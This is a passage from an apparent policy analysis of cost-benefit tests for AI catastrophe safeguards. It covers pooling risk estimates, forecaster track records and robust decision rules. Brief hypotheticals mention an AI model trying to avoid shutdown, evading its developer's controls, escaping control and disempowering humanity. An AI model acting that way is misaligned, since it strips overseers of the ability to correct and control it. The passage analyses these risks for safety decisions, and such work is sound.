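More effective spending can lower the best amount, because society needs less of it to remove most of the risk. None of these changes brings the figure below 5% of GDP. But when Jones varied the inputs together in 10 million simulated cases, the best amount was zero in 33.1% of them and at least 1% of GDP a year in 65.1%. The mean was 8.1%. The best amount was between zero and 1% in fewer than 2% of cases, so in this model society should usually spend either a lot or nothing.

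The cases with no spending combine a low risk with spending that does little to reduce it. Jones gives an approximate rule: spend nothing if

**ξ × T × W < 1**

where ξ is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, T is the number of years until the danger arrives, and W is what the removable risk would be worth avoiding, in years of GDP. In the main case this is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, well above 1. Lowering the risk from 1% to 0.1% reduces it to 0.3, and the best amount to spend is zero. Less extreme changes can do the same in combination. Halving the risk leaves the best amount at 8.3% of GDP, and reducing the removable share to 20% leaves it at 5.9%, but doing both makes it zero.

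Jones's model therefore has its own break-even probability. With the other inputs at their main values, solving his equation exactly shows that society should spend nothing if the risk is below about 0.24%. The 2022 superforecasters' median forecast for extinction by 2050 was 0.03%, so anyone who accepted that figure and Jones's other inputs would reject the spending.

Two further simulations gave higher spending. When Jones counted the welfare of a future population as large as today's, the share of cases with no spending fell to 15.0%. When he valued only people now alive but let the risk range up to 10% instead of 2%, that share fell to 12.8%, and spending at least 1% of GDP was worthwhile in 86.5% of cases. In an interview with Gilson (2026), he said he could not give an exact figure for the right amount but thought it was far more than anyone spends now.

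### Shulman and Thornley's case for government spending

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion without a simulation. They consider catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people, and mostly rely on probabilities published by others. The philosopher Toby Ord put the risk over the next century at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Combining these gives 17% a century, or about 1.85% a decade if the risk is constant. For AI, they also cite Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of more than 10% by 2070 and a survey of machine learning researchers whose median estimate was 5%.

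They propose that the US government fund a package of precautions, including vaccine prototypes, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, nuclear arms control and AI safety research, costing less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume that the package would lower the probability of catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. On average, that would save 181,500 American lives, the only lives they count. At $7 million per life, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, and with a discount rate of 7% a year, the benefit is $646 billion. Less cautious assumptions, including a reduction of 0.5 percentage points, make the benefit more than 20 times the cost.

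Shulman and Thornley write that their risk estimates need not be accurate, because it is often enough that the risks exceed "some low value". On their most cautious assumptions, the package breaks even if it lowers the risk by about 0.06 percentage points, and a baseline risk of 1.85% is easily large enough to allow that. They support their figure of a 0.1-point reduction by asking readers to imagine a large set of worlds like ours and to accept that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. They call this a low bar, and it may be, but the result depends most on this assumption, which rests on their judgement.

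Their argument for the pandemic precautions is stronger because it doesn't depend on the probability of an unprecedented disaster. They cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. On that estimate, lowering the annual chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, more than the precautions would cost. The world has had about one pandemic that bad in a century, so the assessor can start from an observed frequency. An AI safeguard that also prevented common harms, such as fraud or cyberattacks, could pass the gross disproportion test in the same way, without its developer having to settle p.

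### Why a large budget does not justify every safeguard

A developer can't decide on one safeguard from these results alone, because Jones's model uses a single measure of how well spending works for everything society might buy. In his main case, the first $1 billion of US spending would remove about 0.001% of the risk, which happens to match the safeguard in the example, but that figure describes spending in general. A budget of 1% of GDP, more than $310 billion a year, could include one $1 billion project that removes a hundred times as much risk and another that removes none, and Jones leaves open which measures are effective.

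Shulman and Thornley's package is a clearer example of the problem, because it would pass the test even if the money for AI safety achieved nothing. AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion of costs they list. If AI posed no risk, Ord's figures for pandemics and nuclear war would still give a risk of about 0.8% a decade, and the other precautions could deliver the whole 0.1-percentage-point reduction.

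Conversely, even if the best total in Jones's model is zero because spending in general does too little, a particular safeguard may still be cheap and effective enough to be worth having. His model and Shulman and Thornley's argument also concern what a whole society or its government should spend, and neither includes a disproportion factor, whereas the gross disproportion test sets what one duty-holder must do.

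### Where the ranges come from

GAO warns in *Identifying Factors for the Sensitivity Analysis* that varying inputs by a subjective percentage is not a valid sensitivity analysis, and asks analysts to document where the variation comes from. For the price of steel, an analyst can use past prices. For the probability of AI catastrophe, the documented variation is the set of published estimates, and the assessor still has to choose which to include. An assessor would report that the verdict on the $1 billion safeguard was robust after testing probabilities from 1% to 10%, but fragile after extending the range down to 0.01%.

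The shape of the distribution matters as well as its endpoints. Suppose an assessor simulates the safeguard with F set to 3 and varies only p.

| How the assessor spreads p | Share of runs in which the developer must adopt the safeguard |
|---|---|
| Evenly from 0.1% to 10% | 97% |
| Evenly across orders of magnitude from 0.1% to 10% | 69% |
| Half the runs at 0.12%, half at 20% | 50% |

The first two rows use the same range but differ because spreading the runs evenly from 0.1% to 10% puts about 90% of them above 1%, while spreading them evenly across orders of magnitude puts only half of them there. In the third row, two equally large camps disagree completely about the verdict, so the 50% reflects the size of the camps, not the chance that the safeguard is worth its cost.

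Jones's 65.1% needs the same caution. He spreads the risk evenly from 0% to 2%, so only 1.5% of his 10 million cases fall below the superforecasters' 0.03%. None match the view of the safety leaders, whose lowest answer was above 2%. Jones also varies each input independently. If people who expect a high risk also expect safeguards to fail, the simulation will contain too many cases in which the risk is high and spending works well.

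The assessor can stop if the result holds across a documented range of inputs. If it changes within that range, the analysis shows only that the inputs are too uncertain to settle the test. UKOPA's pipeline operator can then check the failure rates and the price of slabs, but a developer whose safeguard works only until 2030 has no comparable records. The developer could instead combine the estimates into one, use a decision rule that accepts a range, or ask who has the burden of proof when the calculation is inconclusive.

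## Combining the estimates into one probability

When the test requires a safeguard on some estimates but not on others, the developer could try pooling, which means combining several people's probabilities into one. The pooled figure becomes p, and the test gives a single verdict. Pooling makes sense only when the estimates are of the same event, because an average of one person's chance of extinction and another's chance of a million deaths is not the probability of anything. Even then, different ways of pooling can lead to different verdicts.

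### Four pooling rules

The **arithmetic mean** is the sum of the estimates divided by their number:

**p = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) ÷ n**

The arithmetic mean is the right rule if one expert is well informed, the others add nothing, and the assessor doesn't know which one is well informed. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, an essay on a forum popular with forecasters, makes this case and adds that the arithmetic mean keeps probabilities consistent. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the other two. The arithmetic mean gives each event one third. The geometric mean of odds, which the essay opposes, gives each event about 32.5%, so the total is about 97% instead of 100%.

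The **median** is the middle estimate, or the point halfway between the middle two. One extreme answer can't move it far. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the median of participants' forecasts improved on individual accuracy by about one standard deviation.

The **geometric mean of odds** uses odds, o = p ÷ (1 − p), so that a probability of 20% becomes odds of 0.25. The assessor multiplies the n odds together, takes the nth root, and converts the result back to a probability:

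**O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), p = O ÷ (1 + O)**

Forecasters also call taking the geometric mean of odds "averaging the log odds." One argument for it is that very low estimates may reflect real knowledge. If one expert says 10% and another lowers their estimate from 0.1% to 0.001%, the arithmetic mean stays at about 5%, while the geometric mean of odds falls from 1% to 0.1%. Another argument is that if a discovery doubles everyone's odds, the pooled odds double too, which is not generally true of the arithmetic mean.

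**Weighting by track record** gives more influence to people who have forecast well before:

**p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ**, where the weights add up to 1.

Choosing forecasters carefully can matter a lot. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared AI forecasting programs with ten professional forecasters on the website Metaculus. A score of zero meant doing as well as the professionals. A team of the ten best programs scored −0.26, while a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

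### Five estimates and two safeguards

Five experts estimate the probability of the same catastrophe at 0.1%, 0.5%, 2%, 10% and 25%. The highest estimate is 250 times the lowest, but the pooled figures are less than fourfold apart, a smaller gap than the fivefold one between disproportion factors of 2 and 10. With F at 3, the next table applies the pooled figures to the $1 billion safeguard and to a second safeguard that has the same effect but costs $10 billion.

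| Pooling rule | Pooled p | Spending ceiling | $1 billion safeguard | $10 billion safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 7.5% | $18 billion | required | required |
| Median | 2% | $4.8 billion | required | not required |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2.0% | $4.9 billion | required | not required |

All three figures are well above the cheaper safeguard's break-even probability of 0.42%, so the test can be applied to it without choosing between the rules. Weighting the experts unequally would not easily change that. The expert who said 0.1% would need about 97% of the total weight to bring the weighted mean below break-even, if the other four shared the rest equally.

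The $10 billion safeguard has a break-even probability of 4.2%, which lies between the median and the arithmetic mean of the estimates, so the verdict depends on the pooling rule. The same is true of any safeguard with this effect that costs between about $5 billion and $18 billion, a narrower range than the one in dispute before pooling.

The assessor must also decide whose estimates to include. The next table shows what happens when a sixth person joins the five.

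| Sixth estimate | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5% | 2% | 2.0% |
| 0.0001% | 6.3% | 1.25% | 0.39% |
| 99.99% | 22.9% | 6% | 15.5% |

With the geometric mean of odds, a single estimate of one in a million brings the pooled figure below 0.42%, and the developer may leave out even the $1 billion safeguard. An estimate of exactly zero, which seven participants in the 2022 tournament gave for extinction, would make the pooled figure zero whatever everyone else said. The arithmetic mean is more sensitive to high estimates. One estimate of 25% among five keeps the mean at 5% or above, even if the other four estimates are zero. An assessor who can choose the participants can therefore still influence the verdict, though less than by choosing a single expert.

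Organised surveys allow less of this. Here are the results of pooling the four groups' median estimates of the probability that at least a tenth of humanity dies, giving each group equal weight.

| Pooling rule | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.28% | 3.4% | 7.9% |
| Median | 0.33% | 3.5% | 8.5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.15% | 2.6% | 6.4% |

All three rules lead to the same decision on the $1 billion safeguard in every column. With the disproportion factor F at 3, the developer may omit the safeguard if it works only until 2030 but must adopt it if it works until 2050 or 2100. The choice of F matters more than the choice of rule. Raising F to 10 lowers the break-even probability to 0.13%, and all three rules then require the safeguard even if it works only until 2030. However, counting the groups equally is a choice, and the AI models may have learned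 from the human groups' published forecasts, in which case some opinions count twice.

### "Dissolving" AI risk

Alex Bates's *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* is the best-known attempt to show that people average estimates of AI risk wrongly. The foundation Open Philanthropy awarded it a third prize in an AI essay contest but noted that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries.

Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk. He asked them to assume that someone invents artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, and to give a probability for each of six steps to catastrophe. The steps include safe systems being harder to build than unsafe ones, AI gaining access to powerful resources, and AI then permanently disempowering humanity. Multiplying the average answers for the six steps gives 18.7%. When Bates asked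 directly for the overall probability, the average answer was 23.2%.

Bates then applied a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used to study why humans have found no alien civilisations. A computer picks one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplies the six answers, and repeats this 5,000 times. The geometric mean of odds was 1.6%. Just over half of the results were below 3%, and about one in 20 was 50% or higher. Bates concluded that we probably live in a low-risk world, but that there is a small chance the danger is very great.

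The results are lopsided because a very low answer changes the product by a larger factor than a high answer can. If a typical answer is 60%, replacing one with 6% divides the product by ten, while replacing one with 100% multiplies it by only about 1.7. With six steps, there is a good chance of drawing at least one very low answer.

Critics object first to drawing the answer to each step independently. Suppose one respondent answers 10% to every step and another answers 80%. Their overall probabilities are one in a million and 26%, with a mean of 13%. If a computer picks at random between their answers at each step, the mean falls to 0.8%, because most of the mixed chains contain several of the optimist's answers. But people who are optimistic about one step may be optimistic about the others, and no real person holds the mixed views. Bates acknowledged that the method fails if the answers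 are strongly correlated, but found only modest correlations in the survey.

Another objection is that the six-step model assumes that a catastrophe requires many things to go wrong. If AI could cause one by any of several routes, avoiding catastrophe would mean avoiding all of them, and the same method would make high-risk worlds more common.

The choice of average affects the result more than the mixing or the correlations do. The arithmetic mean of Bates's simulated results was about 9.6%, six times the headline figure. Keeping each respondent's six answers together gives an arithmetic mean of about 17% and a geometric mean of odds of about 2.3%. Switching from the arithmetic mean to the geometric mean of odds divides the estimate by six or seven, whereas mixing the answers lowers the arithmetic mean by a little less than half.

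### The average that belongs in the test

For one person's uncertainty, the mathematics favours the arithmetic mean. Suppose an assessor thinks the probability of catastrophe is equally likely to be 0.1% or 19.9%. In 1,000 worlds like ours, half with each probability, about 100 would suffer a catastrophe, so the assessor should use 10%. The geometric mean of odds is 1.6%, which would predict only 16. More generally, if the assessor gives weight wᵢ to each possible probability pᵢ, the expected number of deaths avoided is

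**N × r × (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ)**

and the sum in brackets is an arithmetic mean. Expected benefit is proportional to the mean of the decision-maker's own distribution, even if most of that distribution lies far below the mean. If an assessor treated Bates's simulated results as their own beliefs, the right input would be 9.6%, not 1.6%.

This does not settle how to combine other people's estimates, because the assessor first has to decide what to believe after hearing them. The replies to *Average probabilities, not log odds* include a good counterexample to the arithmetic mean. If nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million and a tenth person puts it at one in ten, the mean is about one in 100, and buying a ticket looks worthwhile. The essay's defenders answer that the person who disagrees sometimes knows more. For example, nine people might think it almost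 impossible that they will catch a virus containing a particular genetic sequence, while a tenth person has looked the sequence up and found it in every strain of Covid-19.

The correct combined probability can lie outside the range of the estimates. If two experts start at 50% and each finds independent evidence against an event that lowers their estimate to 25%, the combined probability should be about 10%. If they start at 10% and independent evidence raises each estimate to 25%, it should be 50%. An assessor who sees only the two final estimates of 25% can't tell which case applies.

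The choice therefore depends on why the experts disagree. The geometric mean of odds is reasonable if they hold different amounts of the same evidence. One of the essay's readers simulated experts who each saw the same developing story at a different moment, and the geometric mean of odds gave better forecasts than the arithmetic mean of probabilities. The arithmetic mean is better if the experts have incompatible views of the world and one is roughly right. The adversarial collaboration on AI risk looks more like the second case, because the two camps read the same material, understood each other's arguments and still disagreed.

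That makes the arithmetic mean the better default for AI catastrophe, though not by a wide margin. Readers of the essay reported that medians and averages of log odds had outperformed the arithmetic mean on forecasting questions with known answers. But those were ordinary questions, where extreme forecasts are often well founded, so the results may not apply here.

An assessor who uses the arithmetic mean should also multiply each expert's p by the same expert's r before averaging, because the benefit of a safeguard depends on p × r. If a pessimist puts p at 20% and r at 0.1%, and an optimist puts p at 0.12% and r at 10%, the mean of their absolute risk reductions is 0.016%. Averaging p and r separately and then multiplying gives 0.51%, which is about 30 times as high.

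### What track records show about AI

If one group had clearly forecast better than the others, the assessor could give it more weight. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on the 2022 tournament's short-run questions, but experts were more accurate on those about AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that AI later made on four tests, and experts gave 24.6%. The largest surprise was AI's gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

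Later forecasts had the same fault. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress most, experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. AI appears to have solved one in September 2026. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that, as recently as that summer, leading human and AI forecasters had put the chance of AI solving one in 2026 at only 5%.

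These results are a stronger reason to give superforecasters less weight on how soon powerful AI will arrive than on how dangerous it will be. In the tournament's follow-up survey, superforecasters thought extinction much less likely than AI experts did, even when both groups assumed the same early arrival of powerful AI. Faster progress also does not necessarily mean faster effects on the world. Todd points out that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now.

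On the four AI tests, the experts gave what happened between about 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the four ratios gives 65, so the tests would favour the experts by 65 to 1 if they were independent evidence. But generally fast progress would explain all four results, so the tests are not independent and the real ratio must be much lower. Weighting the two groups equally gives a mean probability of 2.9% for the death of a tenth of humanity by 2050. Weighting the experts 65 to 1 raises it only to 4.9%, because the experts' higher figure already dominates the equal-weighted mean. The $1 billion safeguard is required under either weighting. The $10 billion safeguard is required once the experts have a little over four times the superforecasters' weight, and four surprising test results are not enough for an assessor to judge whether that is too much.

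### AI forecasters

In 2026, AI systems became about as accurate as the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) had described a system whose results were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters' on ForecastBench, a benchmark on which AI systems forecast real events. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed several such systems. One, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets. These questions often require judgement about one-off events.

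The institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them. *Not So Fast*, by the forecasting company Good Judgment, objects that this compares improving AI systems with a fixed human baseline. The Metaculus results don't have that weakness, and they also show near-parity. The ten professionals led the best programs by 0.26 points a question, a difference that was far from statistically significant.

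AI forecasters are cheap, quick and available to everyone, so a regulator could require all developers to use the same ones. For *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) used one system to estimate the probability that the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The estimate was 7%, and it took five minutes and cost $8. A second system's estimate was 8.8%, and a human superforecaster's was between 5% and 10%. Agreement this close would greatly narrow a contested cost band, but nobody can check the forecasts until 2040, and all three forecasters could be wrong in the same way.

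Parity on ordinary questions may not extend to the questions a developer needs answered. To estimate r, a system has to predict how a safeguard would change the probability of catastrophe. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The institute is now testing causal forecasts with a computer strategy game because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes, which they can't do with an AI catastrophe.

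### Why short-run accuracy may not carry over

Forecasters build good records largely by knowing how often things happen and how slowly they change. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not occur, or slow trends, which continued. A person who expects the world to go on as before will score well on such questions and may also give a low probability of catastrophe. Those scores do not show that the low probability is right, since anyone who predicts no catastrophe will be correct every year until one happens.

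Uneventful years provide very little evidence. Compare a forecaster who puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.01% a year with one who puts it at 0.1%. Four years without a catastrophe are more likely on the first view by a factor of

**(0.9999 ÷ 0.999)⁴ ≈ 1.004**

so someone who began by trusting the two equally should now favour the first by 50.1% to 49.9%. An assessor could learn more from events that the two forecasters expect to come before a catastrophe, such as an AI system escaping its developer's control, but only if the forecasters have given different probabilities for those events. In the adversarial collaboration, even the best such questions would have closed little of the gap by 2030.

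The tournament's next large set of answers arrives in 2030 and may show whether people who forecast well over eight years hold different views about catastrophe from those who forecast well over three. Until then, the assessor can use track records to help reject careless forecasters, but not to tell which careful ones are right about catastrophe.

### A group's belief and a developer's assessment

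A pooled probability describes what a group would believe if it had to agree on one number. Under the gross disproportion test, however, the duty-holder must assess its own risk, and a developer may know things that the group does not. Suppose a survey yields a 0.3% probability of catastrophe, but the developer's unpublished tests show that its new model often tries to avoid being shut down. The developer could not rely on the survey and ignore its own results. Likewise, a developer with strong evidence that its model is safe could argue for a lower probability than the survey's.

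Pooling also hides how much people disagree. Five experts who all say 2% have the same median as the five whose estimates run from 0.1% to 25%, although two of the second five think the risk is at least five times higher than that. HSE expects "cautious best estimates" from duty-holders, and a median is not cautious in that sense, since up to half of the group may think it too low. The arithmetic mean is more sensitive to the higher estimates, but only because of how it is calculated. If the developer needs to show caution about the disagreement itself, it has to keep the separate estimates and find a way to decide using all of them.

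## Decision rules that use a range of probabilities

A robust decision rule chooses an action from a set of probabilities without reducing the set to one number. Statisticians, economists, philosophers and engineers have proposed several such rules, mostly for problems far removed from safety law. Rough versions of two have appeared in the debates over ALARP and AI. HSE judges by a bad case when it lets an assessor assume that a suspected carcinogen causes cancer. Narayanan and Kapoor come close to a unanimity rule when they advise governments to prefer AI policies that help even if the risk is negligible.

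To compare the rules, suppose an assessor of the $1 billion safeguard uses the full range of probabilities from 0.1% to 10% and sets F at 3. The test is the same whether we multiply the benefit by F or divide the cost by F, and dividing the cost gives a weighted cost of $333 million.

| | p = 0.1% | p = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | $80 million | $8 billion |
| Benefit minus weighted cost | −$253 million | +$7.7 billion |

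### Judging by the worst case

In a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961, one urn holds 50 black balls and 50 red ones, and a second holds 100 black and red balls in unknown proportions. People can win $100 by betting on the colour of a ball drawn from either urn. They typically don't care which colour they bet on, but prefer the first urn. No single probability of drawing black from the second urn explains this, because if it is below one half, the probability of drawing red is above one half.

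Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, explain the preference by giving the person a set of probabilities, C, and a cautious way of using it. The person values each option f at its lowest expected utility,

**min E_P[u(f)] over all P in C,**

and chooses the option with the highest such value. If the share of black balls in the second urn could be anything from 40% to 60%, a bet on either colour is worth at least $40 on average, compared with $50 for the first urn.

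With or without the safeguard, the expected loss is highest when p is 10%, because the safeguard still leaves 99.999% of the risk. The expected loss is then $800 trillion without the safeguard and $8 billion less with it. That reduction exceeds the weighted cost of $333 million, so the developer must adopt the safeguard. The rule in effect puts the highest admitted probability into the ALARP inequality.

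The result depends on applying the rule to total outcomes. An assessor who applied it to the safeguard's net benefit would find a worst case of −$253 million, compare that with zero for doing nothing, and leave the safeguard out. The two methods always give the same answer with a single probability, but they can differ here because Gilboa and Schmeidler weaken a standard axiom of decision theory. In their theory, adding the same uncertain loss to both options can change the choice, although adding the same fixed sum never does. Their rule ranks options by final outcomes, so the calculation using total outcomes is the correct one, but a developer could easily present the net-benefit figure as "the worst case".

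### Weighting the extremes

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a less pessimistic rule that takes a weighted average of the worst and best cases. Binmore (2015), in *A minimal extension of Bayesian decision theory*, applies the idea to an event's upper and lower probabilities. For the safeguard this gives

**p = (1 − h) × p_low + h × p_high**

where h is the weight on the high estimate. The weighted probability reaches the break-even value of 0.42% when h is 3.2%, so the developer must adopt the safeguard unless the assessor almost ignores the high end of the range. Setting h to 100% reproduces the worst-case rule.

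The formula differs from pooling because it uses only the lowest and highest estimates, and because h measures how cautious the decision-maker is rather than how credible each estimate is. No statute or regulator's guidance gives a value for h. That hardly matters for the $1 billion safeguard but would matter for a more expensive one.

### Minimax regret

Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, thought it "utterly untenable" for statistics to judge options by their worst outcome alone. His example is a person who suspects that a ladder is defective. A new ladder costs 1 unit. Using the old one brings a gain of 1 if it is sound and an injury worth 10 if it is not. A person who looks only at the worst outcome will throw the old ladder away even if every test suggests that it is sound, because no test rules out the injury. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule avoids this result when the set of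 probabilities excludes high chances of a defect. If the chance of a defect is at most 10%, the expected loss from using the old ladder is at most 0.1 units, which is less than the price of a new one.

Savage compared options by what he called loss and others call regret, meaning the difference between what an option brings and what the best option would have brought. He then chose the option whose largest regret is smallest. In a version for groups, the members share the same values but hold different probabilities, and each member calculates the expected regret using their own probability. That fits a dispute about p almost exactly:

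- If the developer adopts the safeguard, the largest regret is $253 million, felt by the person who puts p at 0.1%.
- If the developer leaves it out, the largest regret is $7.7 billion, felt by the person who puts p at 10%.

The developer should therefore adopt it. With only two options, this rule gives the same result as the ordinary inequality with p set halfway between the two extremes, here 5.05%.

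Savage also allowed the group to choose at random. If the developer followed his rule strictly, it would adopt the safeguard with a probability of about 97%, which would lower the largest expected regret to $245 million. A regulator is unlikely to accept a lottery over a safety measure. Savage gave an example in which choosing at random is absurd. A person following the individual version of the rule would toss a coin to choose a side in an even bet on whether petrol engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970, though almost anyone would bet that they would not be.

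He defended the group rule only as a compromise for cases where the largest regret is small enough that no member feels the group is making a serious mistake. The $1 billion safeguard is such a case, because the most sceptical person gives up $253 million to spare the most worried person a regret thirty times as large.

### What every probability supports

In *Knightian Decision Theory* (1986), the economist Truman Bewley drops the assumption that a person can always rank two options. One option is better than another only if its expected utility is higher under every probability in the set. The safeguard is worse than doing nothing at 0.1% and better at 10%, so the rule does not rank the two. It ranks them only if the safeguard costs less than $240 million, so that it is required at every probability, or more than $24 billion, so that it is required at none. The costs between those figures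 are the same contested band as before.

Bewley added an assumption of inertia, under which a person keeps the status quo unless an alternative is better under every probability. *Knightian Uncertainty and Expected Utility Theory* (2000), a paper from Australia's central bank, explains that inertia stops people who cannot rank their options from making a series of inconsistent choices. The rule then always produces a decision, but the decision depends on what counts as the status quo. The developer leaves the safeguard out if the status quo is its present practice, but adopts it if the status quo is the legal duty to adopt safeguards.

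In *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010) connect the unanimity rule with the worst-case rule. They call a choice objectively rational if the decision-maker can convince others that it is right, and subjectively rational if others cannot convince the decision-maker that it is wrong. Under their axioms, objectively rational choices follow the unanimity rule and subjectively rational choices follow the worst-case rule, with the same set of probabilities used for both. A developer who adopts the $1 billion safeguard on worst-case grounds can therefore defend the choice, but has no argument that a sceptic must accept.

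The philosopher Isaac Levi asked which options a person may choose, rather than which are better. *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities* (Levi 1999) permits any option that is best under at least one admitted probability. Leaving out the $1 billion safeguard is best at 0.1% and adopting it is best at 10%, so he would permit both. The person may then choose between them by a secondary test, such as the highest worst-case expectation, which here favours adoption. Levi treats that test as optional and as an expression of the person's values, not as a pessimistic estimate of the probability.

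### Assessing safeguards together

Worst-case and unanimity rules can go wrong when an assessor considers safeguards one at a time. Levi discusses the statistician Peter Walley's worry about two gambles. One pays $55 if an event happens and loses $45 if it doesn't, and the other does the reverse. A person with no idea how likely the event is may refuse each gamble when it is offered alone, although taking both guarantees a profit of $10. Levi replies that someone who expects both offers should consider them together.

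AI safeguards can have the same structure. Suppose everyone agrees that the probability of catastrophe is 1%, but nobody knows how much of it comes from misuse and how much from AI escaping control. Two safeguards cost $1 billion each. One removes 0.001% of the risk from misuse, and the other removes 0.001% of the risk from AI escaping control. Either might be worthless, since all the risk might be of the other kind, so neither passes the test by itself on every admitted view. Together their benefit is $800 million however the risk divides, which exceeds their weighted cost of $667 million, so the developer must adopt both.

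### Testing a plan against error

The remaining two rules test how well a plan holds up when the estimates are wrong. In info-gap theory, developed by the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim, the assessor starts with a best guess and a minimum requirement, then asks how wrong the guess can be before the plan might fail the requirement. If the best guess is 1% and the requirement is that the safeguard's cost must not be grossly disproportionate, the tolerable error is

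**1 − (break-even probability ÷ best guess) = 1 − (0.42% ÷ 1%) = 58%.**

Adoption therefore remains right even if the best guess is 2.4 times too high. That margin is smaller than the factor of 3 in UKOPA's old checklist.

An assessor using this method does not need a lowest or highest probability, which helps when nobody agrees on them. But the result depends on the assessor's best guess, because the method considers only errors around that guess. Take a safeguard that works only until 2030. An assessor who starts from the AI models' 0.47% would adopt it, and that verdict holds if 0.47% is an overestimate of no more than 11%. An assessor who starts from the LEAP experts' 0.3% would omit it, and that verdict holds if the true figure is no more than 1.4 times as high. Both verdicts are therefore fragile, and the method does not help the assessor choose between the two starting guesses.

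Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at the research organisation RAND, is more a way of improving plans than a rule for choosing between them. Analysts run each plan through many simulated futures, find the conditions in which it does badly, and change the plan to cope with them. The $1 billion safeguard does badly when the risk turns out to be low, so the developer might build it in stages.

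Suppose it spends $200 million on preparation now, and the other $800 million only if a warning sign appears, such as a model evading its developer's controls. Someone who puts p at 0.1% might put the chance of a warning at 2%. The expected cost is then $216 million, below the $240 million ceiling at that probability. Above 0.42%, the ceiling covers even the full $1 billion. The staged plan can therefore pass the test at both low and high estimates of p, although the original plan passes only at the high ones. But if fewer than nine in ten catastrophes were preceded by a warning early enough to act on, the staged plan would fail at 0.1%.

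### A safeguard on which the rules conflict

Most of these rules favour the $1 billion safeguard, but mainly because it is cheap compared with its benefit at a probability of 10%. Suppose another safeguard has the same effect but costs $15 billion, giving it a weighted cost of $5 billion. The developer could also build a half-strength version for $8 billion.

| Option | Net benefit at 0.1% | Net benefit at 10% | Largest regret |
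|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it out | 0 | 0 | $3 billion |
| Full safeguard | −$4.9 billion | +$3 billion | $4.9 billion |
| Half-strength version | −$2.6 billion | +$1.3 billion | $2.6 billion |

If the choice is between the full safeguard and no safeguard, the worst-case rule requires the safeguard and minimax regret does not. Hurwicz's rule requires it only if the high estimate gets at least 62% of the weight. Neither choice meets Savage's condition for a fair compromise, because each leaves someone with a regret of at least $3 billion.

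Adding the half-strength version creates a further conflict, with three reputable rules giving three different answers for the same probabilities, costs and benefits. Minimax regret now selects the half-strength version as a hedge. Levi's rule excludes it because leaving the safeguard out is better below 6.25% and the full safeguard is better above, so the half-strength version is not best at any probability. The worst-case rule still selects the full safeguard.

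Under minimax regret, an option that nobody adopts can also change the verdict. Suppose the choice between the $15 billion safeguard and nothing is expanded to include a third option that costs $45 billion and removes three times as much risk. At a probability of 10%, the third option has a net benefit of $9 billion, so the regret from doing nothing rises to $9 billion. The largest regret is now $6 billion for the $15 billion safeguard and almost $15 billion for the $45 billion option. The rule therefore selects the $15 billion safeguard, which it rejected before the third option was added. Since duty-holders draw up their own lists of possible measures under ALARP, they could influence the result this way.

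### Which probabilities to admit

None of these rules specifies which probabilities belong in the set. Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that anyone whose choices obey their axioms acts as if they had a particular set and judged each option by its worst case. That set is inferred from the person's choices, and the theorem doesn't rule out an unreasonable one. The next table shows how the maximum a developer must spend on a safeguard with the effect in the example depends on the choice of set, with F still equal to 3.

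| Probabilities admitted | Ceiling by worst case | Ceiling by minimax regret | Unanimity on the $1 billion safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 10% | $24 billion | $12 billion | no verdict |
| Any published figure | $240 billion | $120 billion | no verdict |
| Group medians for 2030 | $1.1 billion | $580 million | no verdict |
| Group medians for 2050 | $14 billion | $8.1 billion | required |

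The rules can conflict even over the original example. With the medians for 2030, the worst-case rule requires the $1 billion safeguard, but minimax regret does not. With the medians for 2050, every rule requires it. The ordinary test also requires it with any one of those medians, so using a robust rule doesn't change the result.

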